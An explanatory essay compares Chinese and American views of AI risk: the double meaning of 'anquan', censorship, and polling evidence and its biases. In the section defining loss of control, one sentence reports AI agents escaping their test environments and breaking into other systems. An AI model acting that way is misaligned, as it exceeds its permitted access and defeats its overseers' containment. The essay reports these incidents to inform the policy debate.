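# How China and the United States See AI Risk, and Whether Chinese Thinkers Could Shape the Debate on Superintelligence

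## What do people mean when they compare Chinese and American views of AI risk?

The United States and China are the two main centres of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and in both countries officials, scientists and company heads argue over what the technology could do to people. The argument grew much more intense in September 2026, when researchers at Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, said publicly that AI beyond human control could destroy humanity within the decade. Reporters began to ask why China seemed calmer, and their answers differ widely. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part of it arises because the question is unclear about which danger people have in mind and whose view counts as China's or America's.

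### Four dangers under one name

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to an agreed classification of AI risks, dividing them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated experts to advise on the report, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers. A comparison of China and the United States needs a fourth category, because both governments also see AI as a possible threat to the state, and that worry overlaps with the other three.

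AI systems can harm jobs and society even when they work as their makers intended. Chen Deli of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI might eliminate most jobs within ten to twenty years and badly disrupt society, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* ("Communists and AI", 2026). He wanted AI companies to tell the public which occupations would disappear first.

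Misuse requires a person with bad intentions. Bengio and colleagues put fraud, blackmail, faked intimate images, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons here.

Governments in particular worry about threats to state security. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that adversaries' abuse of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", as translated in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He was referring to deepfakes and automated accounts that spread political rumours. Bengio and colleagues would classify the same deepfakes as malicious use. In the United States, the corresponding worry is China itself. Washington bans the export of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described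 the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat.

Loss of control (in Chinese official texts usually 失控, *shikong*) means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It ranges from small incidents to human extinction. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes some of the smaller incidents, in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other systems.

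People rarely keep the four kinds of risk apart. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, discusses a Chinese journal article on ChatGPT in which two academics worry about manipulated public opinion, leaked government data, military uses, easier crime, mass unemployment and American dominance. Polls that ask people whether AI worries them also mix these risks together, since a bookkeeper and a computer scientist can both say yes for different reasons. The risks also need different remedies. Retraining workers does nothing about a system that nobody can stop, and chip controls may hold back a rival army without reducing fraud.

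### The vocabulary of the extreme case

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In many arguments about losing control of AI, AGI leads to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next, capability could rise very fast, in what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

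A person can accept one of these claims and reject the next. Someone may expect AGI within a few years but think superintelligence is a fantasy, or expect superintelligence and trust engineers to keep it under control. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports one observer's impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If that impression is right, a Chinese and an American executive could agree that "AI risk" matters and mean the risk from quite different machines.

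Translation can also shift the meaning of terms. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, used 智能爆发 for "intelligence explosion" in November 2026, but some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely as "intelligence burst".

### *Anquan*, or why "AI safety" can mean two things

The word *anquan* (安全) causes the most trouble because it means both "safety" and "security". English speakers use "safety" when something might fail, such as an aircraft or a reactor, and "security" when somebody might attack, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), an English version of a Chinese think tank's white paper, uses the title "AI Security", but its passage on what the term covers begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which most English readers would call safety. Sheehan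 (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes "safety/security" wherever the Chinese is ambiguous.

This is more than a translation problem because *anquan* also has a political sense. Chinese uses one term, 国家安全, for both "national security" and "state security". According to Decoding China, a glossary of Chinese political language, the first purpose of 国家安全 is to protect the Party's hold on power.

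Analysts disagree about what Chinese companies mean by AI *anquan*, a term that can cover both safety and security. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge called 人工智能安全承诺, literally "AI *anquan* commitments". The official English version translates the term as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took the pledge as evidence that Chinese and American developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville disagreed in a 2025 analysis for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language. He compared the pledge with a technical standard on AI *anquan* that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released a few months later. The standard lists 31 main risks, starting with breaches of "core socialist values",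 and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A set of sample questions, produced in part by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a matter of "undermining national unity". Because ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the standard, Colville concludes that they probably understood the pledge in the same way, with political security as the top priority.

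His case is strong for the standard but weaker for the pledge. The standard governs what chatbots tell the public, an area where Chinese regulators have always put politics first. A company can obey it and still fear that an AI system will escape its makers' control. Sheehan had also found an official text that supports the opposite reading. When the Party leadership called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, the clause appeared among provisions on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content appeared in a separate section. He inferred that the leaders meant large-scale dangers to public safety, not censorship. So *anquan* can mean political security in one document and something like disaster prevention in another, and a translated headline rarely gives readers enough context to tell which.

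The two senses can also overlap. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai wants the state to classify existential risk from AI as a national security issue. An English-speaking reader who assumes "security" always means protecting the regime would misread him.

### Who speaks

In China, the Party leadership sets the official position. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, gives the main speeches. The Politburo, made up of the Party's 24 top officials, holds occasional study sessions, and their topics indicate what the leaders consider important. The Cyberspace Administration writes much of the detailed regulation, and companies must file a model with the agency before they can legally launch it. State media vary in authority and tone. People's Daily is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and *Qiushi* is the committee's theoretical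 journal. Global Times is more combative, and China Daily publishes in English.

Senior scientists have more influence in this system than an American might expect. According to Sheehan, academics fill the government's advisory bodies, and business leaders are less eager and less able than their American counterparts to shape public debate. As of 2024, Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen, was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. Chinese news often refers to such scientists as "academicians," meaning members of one of the national academies.

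Companies speak publicly less often, though Thorbecke cites Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu. She also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, which is a reason to be wary of generalizing about what Chinese AI companies think. A few groups outside government and the big firms work on AI safety, the best known being Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a wider circle of "policy entrepreneurs" with foreign contacts who set up a body to represent China in international talks on the most advanced systems.

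In the United States, the AI laboratories dominate the debate, mainly through their chief executives: Amodei at Anthropic, Sam Altman at OpenAI, and Elon Musk at his own AI company. Laboratory employees also speak out, sometimes against their employers. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has held a panel on extinction risk, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. President Trump mostly talks about staying ahead of China. Campaign groups such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute draft open letters and collect signatures. A competitive press repeats the most alarming claims.

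Many comparisons of Chinese and American views of AI risk contrast a Chinese minister with an American engineer and attribute the difference to culture. The difference may come from their jobs instead, and comparing an American official with a Chinese engineer might produce the opposite result.

### Reading statements under censorship

Chinese media work under Party leadership, and platforms take down what censors object to, so anyone who reads Chinese statements about AI sees a filtered sample. Readers can interpret that sample better if they know what has been left out.

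*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese pieces about four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. About 85% of the pieces reported the essays neutrally, many with some urgency. Only 43% mentioned the rivalry between the United States and China, though it is central to all four essays. One financial outlet published a nearly complete translation of an essay by Amodei but left out the paragraph that names the Communist Party as a threat. Because Chinese readers can access the original essays, the author thinks that writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves, without instructions. In this sample, naming the Party was sensitive but discussing human extinction was not. The sample consists mostly of technology and finance media discussing foreign texts, so it cannot show how freely writers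 can criticize China's own AI policy.

One example is Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who wrote on his blog in September 2026 that AI could lead either to communism or to a society in which a few technology companies own nearly everything. He broke off the passage on communism because he feared censors would block it, but he wrote openly that he expected AI to do his own job as well as he does soon. Five days later, the post was still online and a state-owned outlet had covered it sympathetically, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

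Public silence in China is therefore poor evidence that people there are unworried about AI. Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, told the news agency AFP that the two countries' safety problems are more alike than different but that in China they "don't get litigated or go viral in public", as Hürriyet Daily News reported. When an Anthropic researcher resigned that month with a warning about self-improving AI, debate spread around the world. A Chinese engineer with the same fear has to consider how his employer, the platform and the censors might react before he posts, and if he decides not to, nobody outside learns of his fear. People may also say something in public, or to a pollster, that differs from what they privately think, which social scientists call preference falsification. They may hide a fear or profess one that the authorities favour.

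A warning about AI that is published in China and stays up has usually been permitted in some way. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, that it was better to slow down a little and lay firm foundations for safety than to rush and lead humanity into ruin. The newspaper would not have printed that by accident, but permission falls well short of endorsement. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), which carried the interview in English, added that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own. Global Times is a clearer example, because it reported a warning but rejected the proposed remedy. On 10 September 2026 a state news site carried its report of the Anthropic researchers' "doomsday warning", which Cowhig translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). Three days later, according to CNA's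 *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Global Times attacked Anthropic's proposal to slow down as a "Cold War playbook" against China.

American statements warrant skepticism for a different reason. No one has to approve them in advance, but many of the most vocal speakers are promoting a company or running for office.

### Two summaries to test

Most writing on the subject makes one of two claims. The first is that China is unworried. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), an article by Lily Kuo of the New York Times, opens with Silicon Valley's fear of an AI that nobody can stop and an imagined reply from Beijing, which is to pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. The second claim is that China has come to take safety seriously. Sheehan wrote in 2024 of "mounting evidence" that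 China shares the concern about extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further, saying that China cares about the same safety risks as Americans do. Colville wrote his analysis largely to dispute this.

Some views fall in between. *China also thinks AI could kill us* (Mint, 2026) describes China as worried about doomsday but determined to catch up with the United States first. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how they are "framed and prioritised". Framing here means choosing which dangers to name, whom to blame and what remedy to propose.

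A writer could quote Gao Wen to show either that China is unworried about AI risk or that it has come to share the worry. In 2021 he and his co-authors wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe unless people prepared sufficient countermeasures. In 2024 he called AGI a distant possibility. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, he said that "development is paramount" and opposed a general slowdown, but accepted limits on systems that could rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. These statements need not conflict, because someone can believe that a machine would be catastrophic, think it far off, and see no reason to stop work today. To test either summary fairly, researchers have to ask comparable people in both countries separate questions about whether they believe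 in the danger, when they expect it, and what they would give up for precautions.

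## What do surveys say about the two publics?

Polls of the general public come closest to that test, because a pollster can ask ordinary adults in both countries the same question. Chinese respondents were more positive about AI than American ones, by 34 percentage points in one large survey and by more than 40 in another. These surveys include very little on loss of control or extinction, since the pollsters mostly asked about products, jobs and trust.

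### How large the gap is

The most quoted figures come from the polling company Ipsos, which asks people each year whether they agree with statements about AI, including that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks". Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of AI statistics, reprinted the results. The magazine Asterisk, citing the index, reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents agreed with the statement, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. Across all 30 countries, 59% agreed.

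The gap is several years old. *Survey*, a poll of elite Chinese students, cites a 2022 Ipsos finding that 78% of respondents in China and 35% in the United States saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services. Of the students polled, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. Stanford HAI puts the Chinese rise in the Ipsos figure since 2022 at nine points, which would make the 2025 figure about 87%. That number may be hard to check at its source because, according to a footnote in Stanford's index, Ipsos gave Stanford the 2025 Chinese data but may have left them out of its own published reports.

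Another large survey is useful here because a different team ran it and worded the question differently. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries, with funding from the university and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In the figures that Wang (2026) takes from the study in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, 69% of respondents in China said that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% in the United States.

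The two surveys differ by more than fifteen points on how positive Chinese people are, most likely because they asked the question differently. Ipsos counted the people who agreed with a favourable statement. The Melbourne study seems to have allowed a middle answer, because 69% of its Chinese respondents put benefits ahead and 10% put risks ahead, which leaves about a fifth who did neither. The American figure is also lower in the Melbourne study, and the gap between the countries hardly changes. That gap is more reliable than either country's level.

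Sampling error can't explain it either. Ipsos surveyed an average of about 770 people per country, and the Melbourne team about 1,030. With random samples of that size, a national figure would rarely be off by more than four percentage points.

China is also less unusual than a two-country comparison makes it look. More than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, as in China, and Stanford HAI ranks Southeast Asia among the most optimistic regions in the world. Gillespie and colleagues found the same divide by income, with 84% of people in emerging economies accepting the use of AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones. An explanation of China's optimism should probably also account for Indonesia's, which makes explanations that rely on something found only in China less convincing.

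### What sixty people can show

Smaller studies are often cited in the same discussions and need more careful interpretation. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 people in Germany with 60 in China. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios about what AI might do in the coming decade for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The Chinese participants were more optimistic about what AI would do for society than the more cautious German participants.

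Each of the 60 Chinese participants rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so about 13 of them rated any given scenario. On the German side, about 11 did. Even if everyone in both groups had answered the same yes-or-no question, and the samples had been random, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been roughly 19 points. The samples were not random. Brauner and colleagues chose the two countries because they had easy access to participants there, and they call the work exploratory.

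The researchers also calculated how strongly each group's ratings of risk and benefit predicted its overall judgment of AI. Among the Germans, benefit weighed about twice as much as risk (0.715 against 0.337). Among the Chinese participants, the two weighed almost the same (0.484 and 0.463). Risk therefore counted for more among the Chinese participants than among the Germans, even though the Chinese were more optimistic. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese people just don't think about risk. The result would be important if it held up, but with samples this small it is only a hypothesis for others to test. The comparison is also with Germans, who may differ from Americans.

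### The worries inside Chinese optimism

The Melbourne study asked about worry as well as benefit, and the Chinese answers are less positive than the headline. The China summary of University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 67% of respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, and 51% had experienced or seen such outcomes themselves. The most common complaint was inaccuracy, which 62% reported. Seven in ten were unsure whether they could trust what they read online, because AI might have written it.

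On regulation the Chinese respondents look fairly ordinary, with one exception.

| | China | All 47 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or approve of AI | 92% | 72% |
| Believe that AI needs regulation | 63% | 70% |
| Think current laws or safeguards are adequate | 69% | 43% |
| Want action against AI-generated misinformation | 86% | 87% |

People in China are nearly as likely as people elsewhere to want rules for AI, but they are much more likely to believe the existing rules are good enough. People who think the authorities have a danger under control can report little anxiety about it even if they consider it serious, so China's greater optimism about AI may partly reflect greater confidence in government.

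The American figures support the same conclusion. Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey. The average was 54%, and Singapore had 81%. Americans who don't expect responsible regulation have a reason to be nervous even about a fairly modest technology.

Although 69% of the Chinese respondents called the safeguards sufficient, only 49% said they were aware of any AI regulations or policies in their country. At least 20% of the whole sample therefore approved of the safeguards without knowing of any AI rules. They may have been expressing general trust in the state or giving the answer that seemed polite or prudent.

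### What American polls add

Americans are most pessimistic about work. In a survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, found that 23% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next twenty years. Nearly two-thirds expected fewer jobs, and only 5% expected more. Respondents were most optimistic about medical care, where 44% expected a positive effect. Stanford HAI compares these answers with those of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, of whom 73% were positive about jobs and 84% about medical care.

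The gap on jobs between experts and the public in one country is 50 points. This is larger than the gap between China and the United States on benefits, although the questions differ too much for an exact comparison. Experts and the public agreed on elections, where about one in ten of each group expected AI to do any good.

Ipsos also found Chinese respondents among the most hopeful about AI's effect on their own jobs and on the job market. In the United States, 33% expected AI to make their own job better, below the global average of 40%. In China, 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide. These questions concern everyday tools, so people could answer them without ever having considered superintelligence.

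The latest American survey, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), covers the rivalry with China. Pew questioned 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. More Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI (36%) than thought their own country was (12%), and a third were not sure. Overall, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, including 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats.

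These numbers matter to the debate over slowing down AI because American officials usually defend speed by pointing to China. The public is divided over that argument, and young people are the least persuaded by it. The survey does not show whether people who care less about the race are more afraid of the technology. Someone might care less about it because AI seems dangerous or because it seems overrated.

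Neither government is widely trusted abroad to regulate AI. In an earlier Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate it effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the European Union.

### Whom an online panel misses

An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small reward. Human Resources Online's *New global study reveals high public adoption of AI across 47 countries* reports that the Melbourne researchers matched their samples to each country's adult population by age, gender and region. Samples matched this way can still differ from the population in other respects. For example, a panel can have the right number of women over fifty from Sichuan but leave out villagers, because nearly all of the women live in the provincial capital and have degrees and smartphones.

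Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies, such as Nigeria, can include too many young, urban and educated people. This bias probably pushes the Chinese figure upward, because young and educated people tend to view AI more favorably. Gillespie and colleagues found that younger people, graduates and high earners trust AI more, and a 20-country survey by S. Wang, which Brauner and colleagues cite, found that men, the young and the educated were more positive about it.

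The Melbourne team found that differences between countries remain after adjusting for age and education, which in effect means comparing a thirty-year-old Chinese graduate with a thirty-year-old American one. This only partly solves the sampling problem, because the adjustment can't recover the opinions of people missing from the sample, such as sixty-year-old farmers who have never seen an online questionnaire.

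Simple arithmetic shows how much damage the missing people could do. Let *c* be the share of Chinese adults whom the panel can reach, *p* the share of those who are positive about AI, and *q* the share of everyone else who is positive. Then

national share = *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *q*

In the Ipsos survey, *p* is 85%. In the worst case, nobody the panel misses thinks well of AI, so *q* is zero. Even then, the national share would fall to the American level of 45% only if the panel reached no more than about 53% of Chinese adults (*c* = 0.45 ÷ 0.85).

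Under milder assumptions, the panel would have to reach even less of the country for the national average to fall to 45%. If 30% of the missing adults were positive, it would have to reach only about 27% of the country. If half of them were positive, the average could not fall that far. If the panel reached four in five adults, the national share would be 68% even if everyone else were negative. The Melbourne figures give nearly the same limit, since 35% divided by 69% is 51%.

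This calculation assumes that the people on the panel think like everyone else who could have joined it. People who volunteer for online surveys may like technology more than neighbours with the same phone and schooling, in which case the true figure for the reachable population would be below 85%. The calculation also limits only the error from people missing from the sample, and doesn't account for respondents who hid their views.

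### Agreement and translation

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer gives them, out of politeness or haste or because they have no view. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with statements, so a stronger tendency to agree in one country than in another could distort its international comparisons.

An older American survey shows how lopsided answers to such statements can be. In GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, from a survey of 2,000 American adults, 84% agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management" and under 5% disagreed. When the researchers put the same sentence about robots to a different group, 82% agreed. Nearly everyone can accept a sentence like that. It would be rash to conclude from such agreement that Americans fear AI, or from agreement with an easily accepted favourable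 sentence that Chinese people don't.

The Ipsos data put a limit on how much acquiescence could matter. Someone who agrees with everything will say both that AI is exciting and that it makes him nervous. Chinese respondents were near the top of the world for excitement, but fewer than half said that AI products made them nervous, so at most half of the Chinese sample could be agreeing with everything. Even if exactly half were, at least 70% of the rest would have to see more benefit than drawback to bring the total to 85%. Acquiescence could plausibly explain why Ipsos found a higher level than the Melbourne researchers did, but it can't make a wary public look enthusiastic.

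Translation adds uncertainty that is harder to quantify. An English question about whether people are "concerned" can use 担心 in Chinese, which means to worry, or 关注, which is closer to following something with interest. Someone optimistic about AI might well say yes to the second. A question about whether AI is "safe" has to use the ambiguous *anquan*. Researchers usually check a translation by having a different translator put the Chinese version back into English and comparing it with the original. Even so, "nervous" and its Chinese counterpart may describe slightly different degrees of unease. A five-point difference on a single emotional word therefore means little, but a forty-point difference across several differently worded questions is unlikely to come from translation alone.

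### Answers that people may not mean

The most serious objection to the Chinese figures is that people might not say what they think. Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that nobody should take Chinese acceptance of AI at face value. Censors have removed articles by people who asked the government to let in foreign AI tools, and by others who warned of AI lowering the quality of creative work. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised a proposed national digital identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. In the United States, digital rights groups, independent unions and public-interest lawyers turn private complaints into public pressure. China has no real counterpart to them, because the state has closed down most such organisations there.

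Wang's argument explains the quiet in Chinese public debate very well, but it explains the polls less well because she does not measure how many people give false answers. She also notes that some complaints circulate freely, especially about scams and lost jobs. As in the articles that AI Frontiers studied, the Party seems to be a more sensitive subject than the technology. A Chinese respondent can probably tell Ipsos that chatbots make him nervous without saying anything politically risky. Whether the country's safeguards are sufficient is a much more sensitive question, and Chinese answers to it in the Melbourne study were unusually favourable.

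Censorship can also shape people's opinions before they are surveyed. Someone who has rarely met sustained criticism of AI may sincerely think well of it, though that opinion might change quickly if the news did. In a Chinese survey by Cui and Wu (2019), heavier media use was associated with a stronger sense of AI's benefits but not with its perceived risks. Brauner and colleagues, who cite the survey, suggest that government control of the media may be the reason.

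Researchers can use a list experiment to detect insincere survey answers. They randomly divide the sample into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and each person reports only how many are true for them. The other group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I think AI will do more good than harm". Because people don't reveal their answer to the sensitive statement, they have little reason to lie about it. If the first group averages 1.6 true statements and the second 2.3, the difference of 0.7 means that about 70% of people accept the sensitive statement. If 85% of the same population accept it when asked directly, then an estimated 15% say they accept it without meaning it.

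Those figures are invented to show the method. Real list experiments are noisy. With 500 people in each group, the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points, so a researcher needs several thousand respondents to detect a modest amount of falsification. The method would also miss opinions that censorship had shaped from the start, because people would report those honestly.

Without such an experiment on AI, we can still calculate how many people would have to be lying for the true share of positive views to be 45% rather than 85%. If lying were the only problem, about 47% of those who gave a positive answer would have to be hiding a negative view. Fewer would have to lie if the panel also missed people with negative views. If it reached 80% of adults and all the rest were negative, the share would fall to 68%, and about a third of the positive answers would have to be false to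 bring it down to 45%. That is still a lot of people lying to a pollster about whether AI products are useful, but it is not absurd, as 47% might seem. It is therefore fair to treat the gap as real while doubting its exact size.

### Benefit questions and catastrophe

Even honest answers from a representative sample about AI's benefits would not show whether people fear a catastrophe. Most of the Chinese respondents in the Melbourne study were concerned about negative outcomes, though only a tenth thought that the risks outweighed the benefits. These views are compatible, just as many drivers think cars do more good than harm but are still afraid of a crash.

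The problem is worse with extreme risks. Suppose a woman in Shanghai thinks that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise make her life much better. She may well say yes when asked whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, since the question is about products. An American who thinks extinction is science fiction but expects to lose his job will say no, and a journalist would then report that he is the one who fears AI.

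An essay in Asterisk also questions what the positive answers mean. It argues that Chinese people who remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s may embrace AI because they dread falling behind. Someone who believes that AI is inevitable and will ruin those who fail to master it has good reason to accept it and call it beneficial. The essay reports that 95% of people in China are willing to accept AI, while 49% believe it will replace jobs. If so, the positive answers reflect both enthusiasm and anxiety, which questions about benefit and trust cannot separate. This is an interpretation, since none of the surveys asked people why they answered as they did. Gillespie and colleagues also found that half of employees across the 47 countries feared being left behind if they did not use AI.

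Pollsters can learn more about how people see the extreme case by asking about it directly. GovAI partly did this in an older survey, which described OpenAI as a non-profit research organisation. The researchers defined a "global risk" as an event that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. They asked 573 Americans how likely AI was to cause widespread harm within ten years, and how large the damage would be if it did. About 28% put the likelihood above 60%. About 15% said the damage would be catastrophic, close to the share who said the same of a failure to deal with climate change, compared with 38% for weapons of mass destruction.

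Separating likelihood from severity is an improvement, because a person can think a danger is both improbable and terrible. But the question described harm far short of extinction. Respondents judged the harm to "several countries or industries", and "catastrophic" was the top of a five-point scale, with no definition. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so its percentages are a poor guide to American opinion now. It does show that support for AI can coexist with concern about it. Some 41% of Americans supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while almost everyone in the sample wanted it carefully managed.

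None of these surveys asked people in both countries the same question about extinction or about machines that nobody can stop. They measure the gap in optimism well but leave the gap in fear of extinction largely unmeasured, and it could be wide, narrow or even reversed. One small hint comes from a comparison of Germans and Chinese by Sindermann and colleagues (2022), described by Brauner and colleagues, which scored acceptance of AI and fear of AI separately. The Chinese participants were more accepting than the Germans, but the researchers could not confirm a difference in fear.

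## What do scientists, students and AI companies in the two countries think about superintelligence?

At least one survey has asked people in China directly whether AI could threaten the human race. In April 2024, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. These are the country's two leading universities, and many of their graduates become influential, so the respondents were far from typical. Only 17% agreed that AI could pose such a threat, and 64% disagreed. Within two and a half years, a Chinese scientist had warned in the Party's main newspaper that superintelligence could end in catastrophe, and Chinese AI companies were openly working towards models that train themselves.

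### What the Beijing students answered

Corvino and Li recruited students through the universities' "Treehole" forums, which only current students can use, and paid each student 3 to 20 yuan. They based their questions on earlier, mostly American polls. *Survey* compares the answers with polls of American adults by YouGov, Monmouth University and the research group Rethink Priorities, and by Harris with the research organisation MITRE.

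| | Beijing students, 2024 | American adults, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Support a six-month pause on large AI systems | 35% | 51% (Rethink Priorities), 58–61% (YouGov) |
| Want the government to regulate AI | 85% | 55% (Monmouth), 70% (Rethink Priorities), 82% (Harris and MITRE) |
| Expect AI to become more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% (Rethink Priorities) |
| See AI as a possible threat to the human race | 17% | 44% (YouGov) |
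| Worry little or not at all about AI in daily life | 49% | 72% (Rethink Priorities) |

The students worried much less than American adults about extinction but more about daily life, even though 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm. The American figures come from adults of every age and level of education, and mostly from a year earlier, when an open letter calling for a pause was still in the news. YouGov's 44% is also at the high end. Its question set no time limit, and Rethink Priorities got lower estimates when it asked about fixed periods such as the next ten or fifty years.

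In the students' most quoted answer, 60.7% disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while 25.7% agreed. Corvino and Li interpret this as a belief that safety requires cooperation. But students who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed, so at most 60.7% held that belief.

Corvino and Li also warn that the questions on cooperation and regulation were political, and that the answers matched the Chinese government's preferences. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid. Cautious students had less reason to hide their opinions about extinction, so their answers about it are more trustworthy than those about cooperation.

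### Third on one list, last on another

Corvino and Li asked the students to rank possible causes of human extinction. The students ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when asked which AI risks worried them most, they ranked existential risk third overall, behind surveillance and misinformation.

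The two answers are consistent because the lists compare different things. A student who gave nuclear war a 5% chance of ending humanity and AI a 1% chance would rank AI below nuclear war, but might still find that 1% chance more troubling than a biased hiring program.

A worried minority could also have pushed existential risk up the list of AI risks. It received the second-most first-choice votes, somewhat fewer than the 26.6% that went to surveillance. The 17% of students who saw a threat to the human race could have cast most of those votes. Existential risk fell behind misinformation when Corvino and Li also counted the lower choices. That can happen to any risk that people tend to rank either first or near the bottom. Suppose ten students rank three risks, with two points for first place and one for second. If four put extinction first and six put it last, it gets eight points. Misinformation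 gets thirteen if three put it first and the other seven put it second.

Like the Chinese respondents, American adults ranked AI last among the causes of extinction when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question.

Half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans, but only 17% saw a threat to the human race. At least about a third of all the students must therefore have expected smarter machines without seeing such a threat, so disbelief in superintelligence can't fully explain why so few were worried. Tsinghua students, who said they were more familiar with AI, were less likely than Peking University students to expect it to surpass humans.

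### Earlier Chinese polls, and what has changed

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, which polled Chinese respondents in 2023. *Survey* reports that 27.4% of them supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65% supported a pause on all research on large models. If the two groups did not overlap, about 33% wanted some kind of pause, close to the 35% of students a year later. Most respondents did not support a pause, but almost 91% said that ethics and safety rules should be mandatory for large models in public-facing services.

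The centre also asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", a term that covered both human-level AI and superintelligence. About 76% thought it could be achieved, though most did not expect it before 2050. *Survey* also reports that around 90% expected it only "after 2120". That would make the answer about 2050 almost redundant, so one of the figures may be wrong.

These polls are out of date, because the students answered before any major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. According to ChinaTalk (2025), Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was the first to do so, at the company's annual conference in 2025. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 then called for the country to "explore pathways" towards AGI, and listed this separately from general-purpose models, as Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.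 Students who thought in 2024 that only foreigners and novelists talked about such machines would find that harder to believe now.

### Scientists who warn of superintelligence

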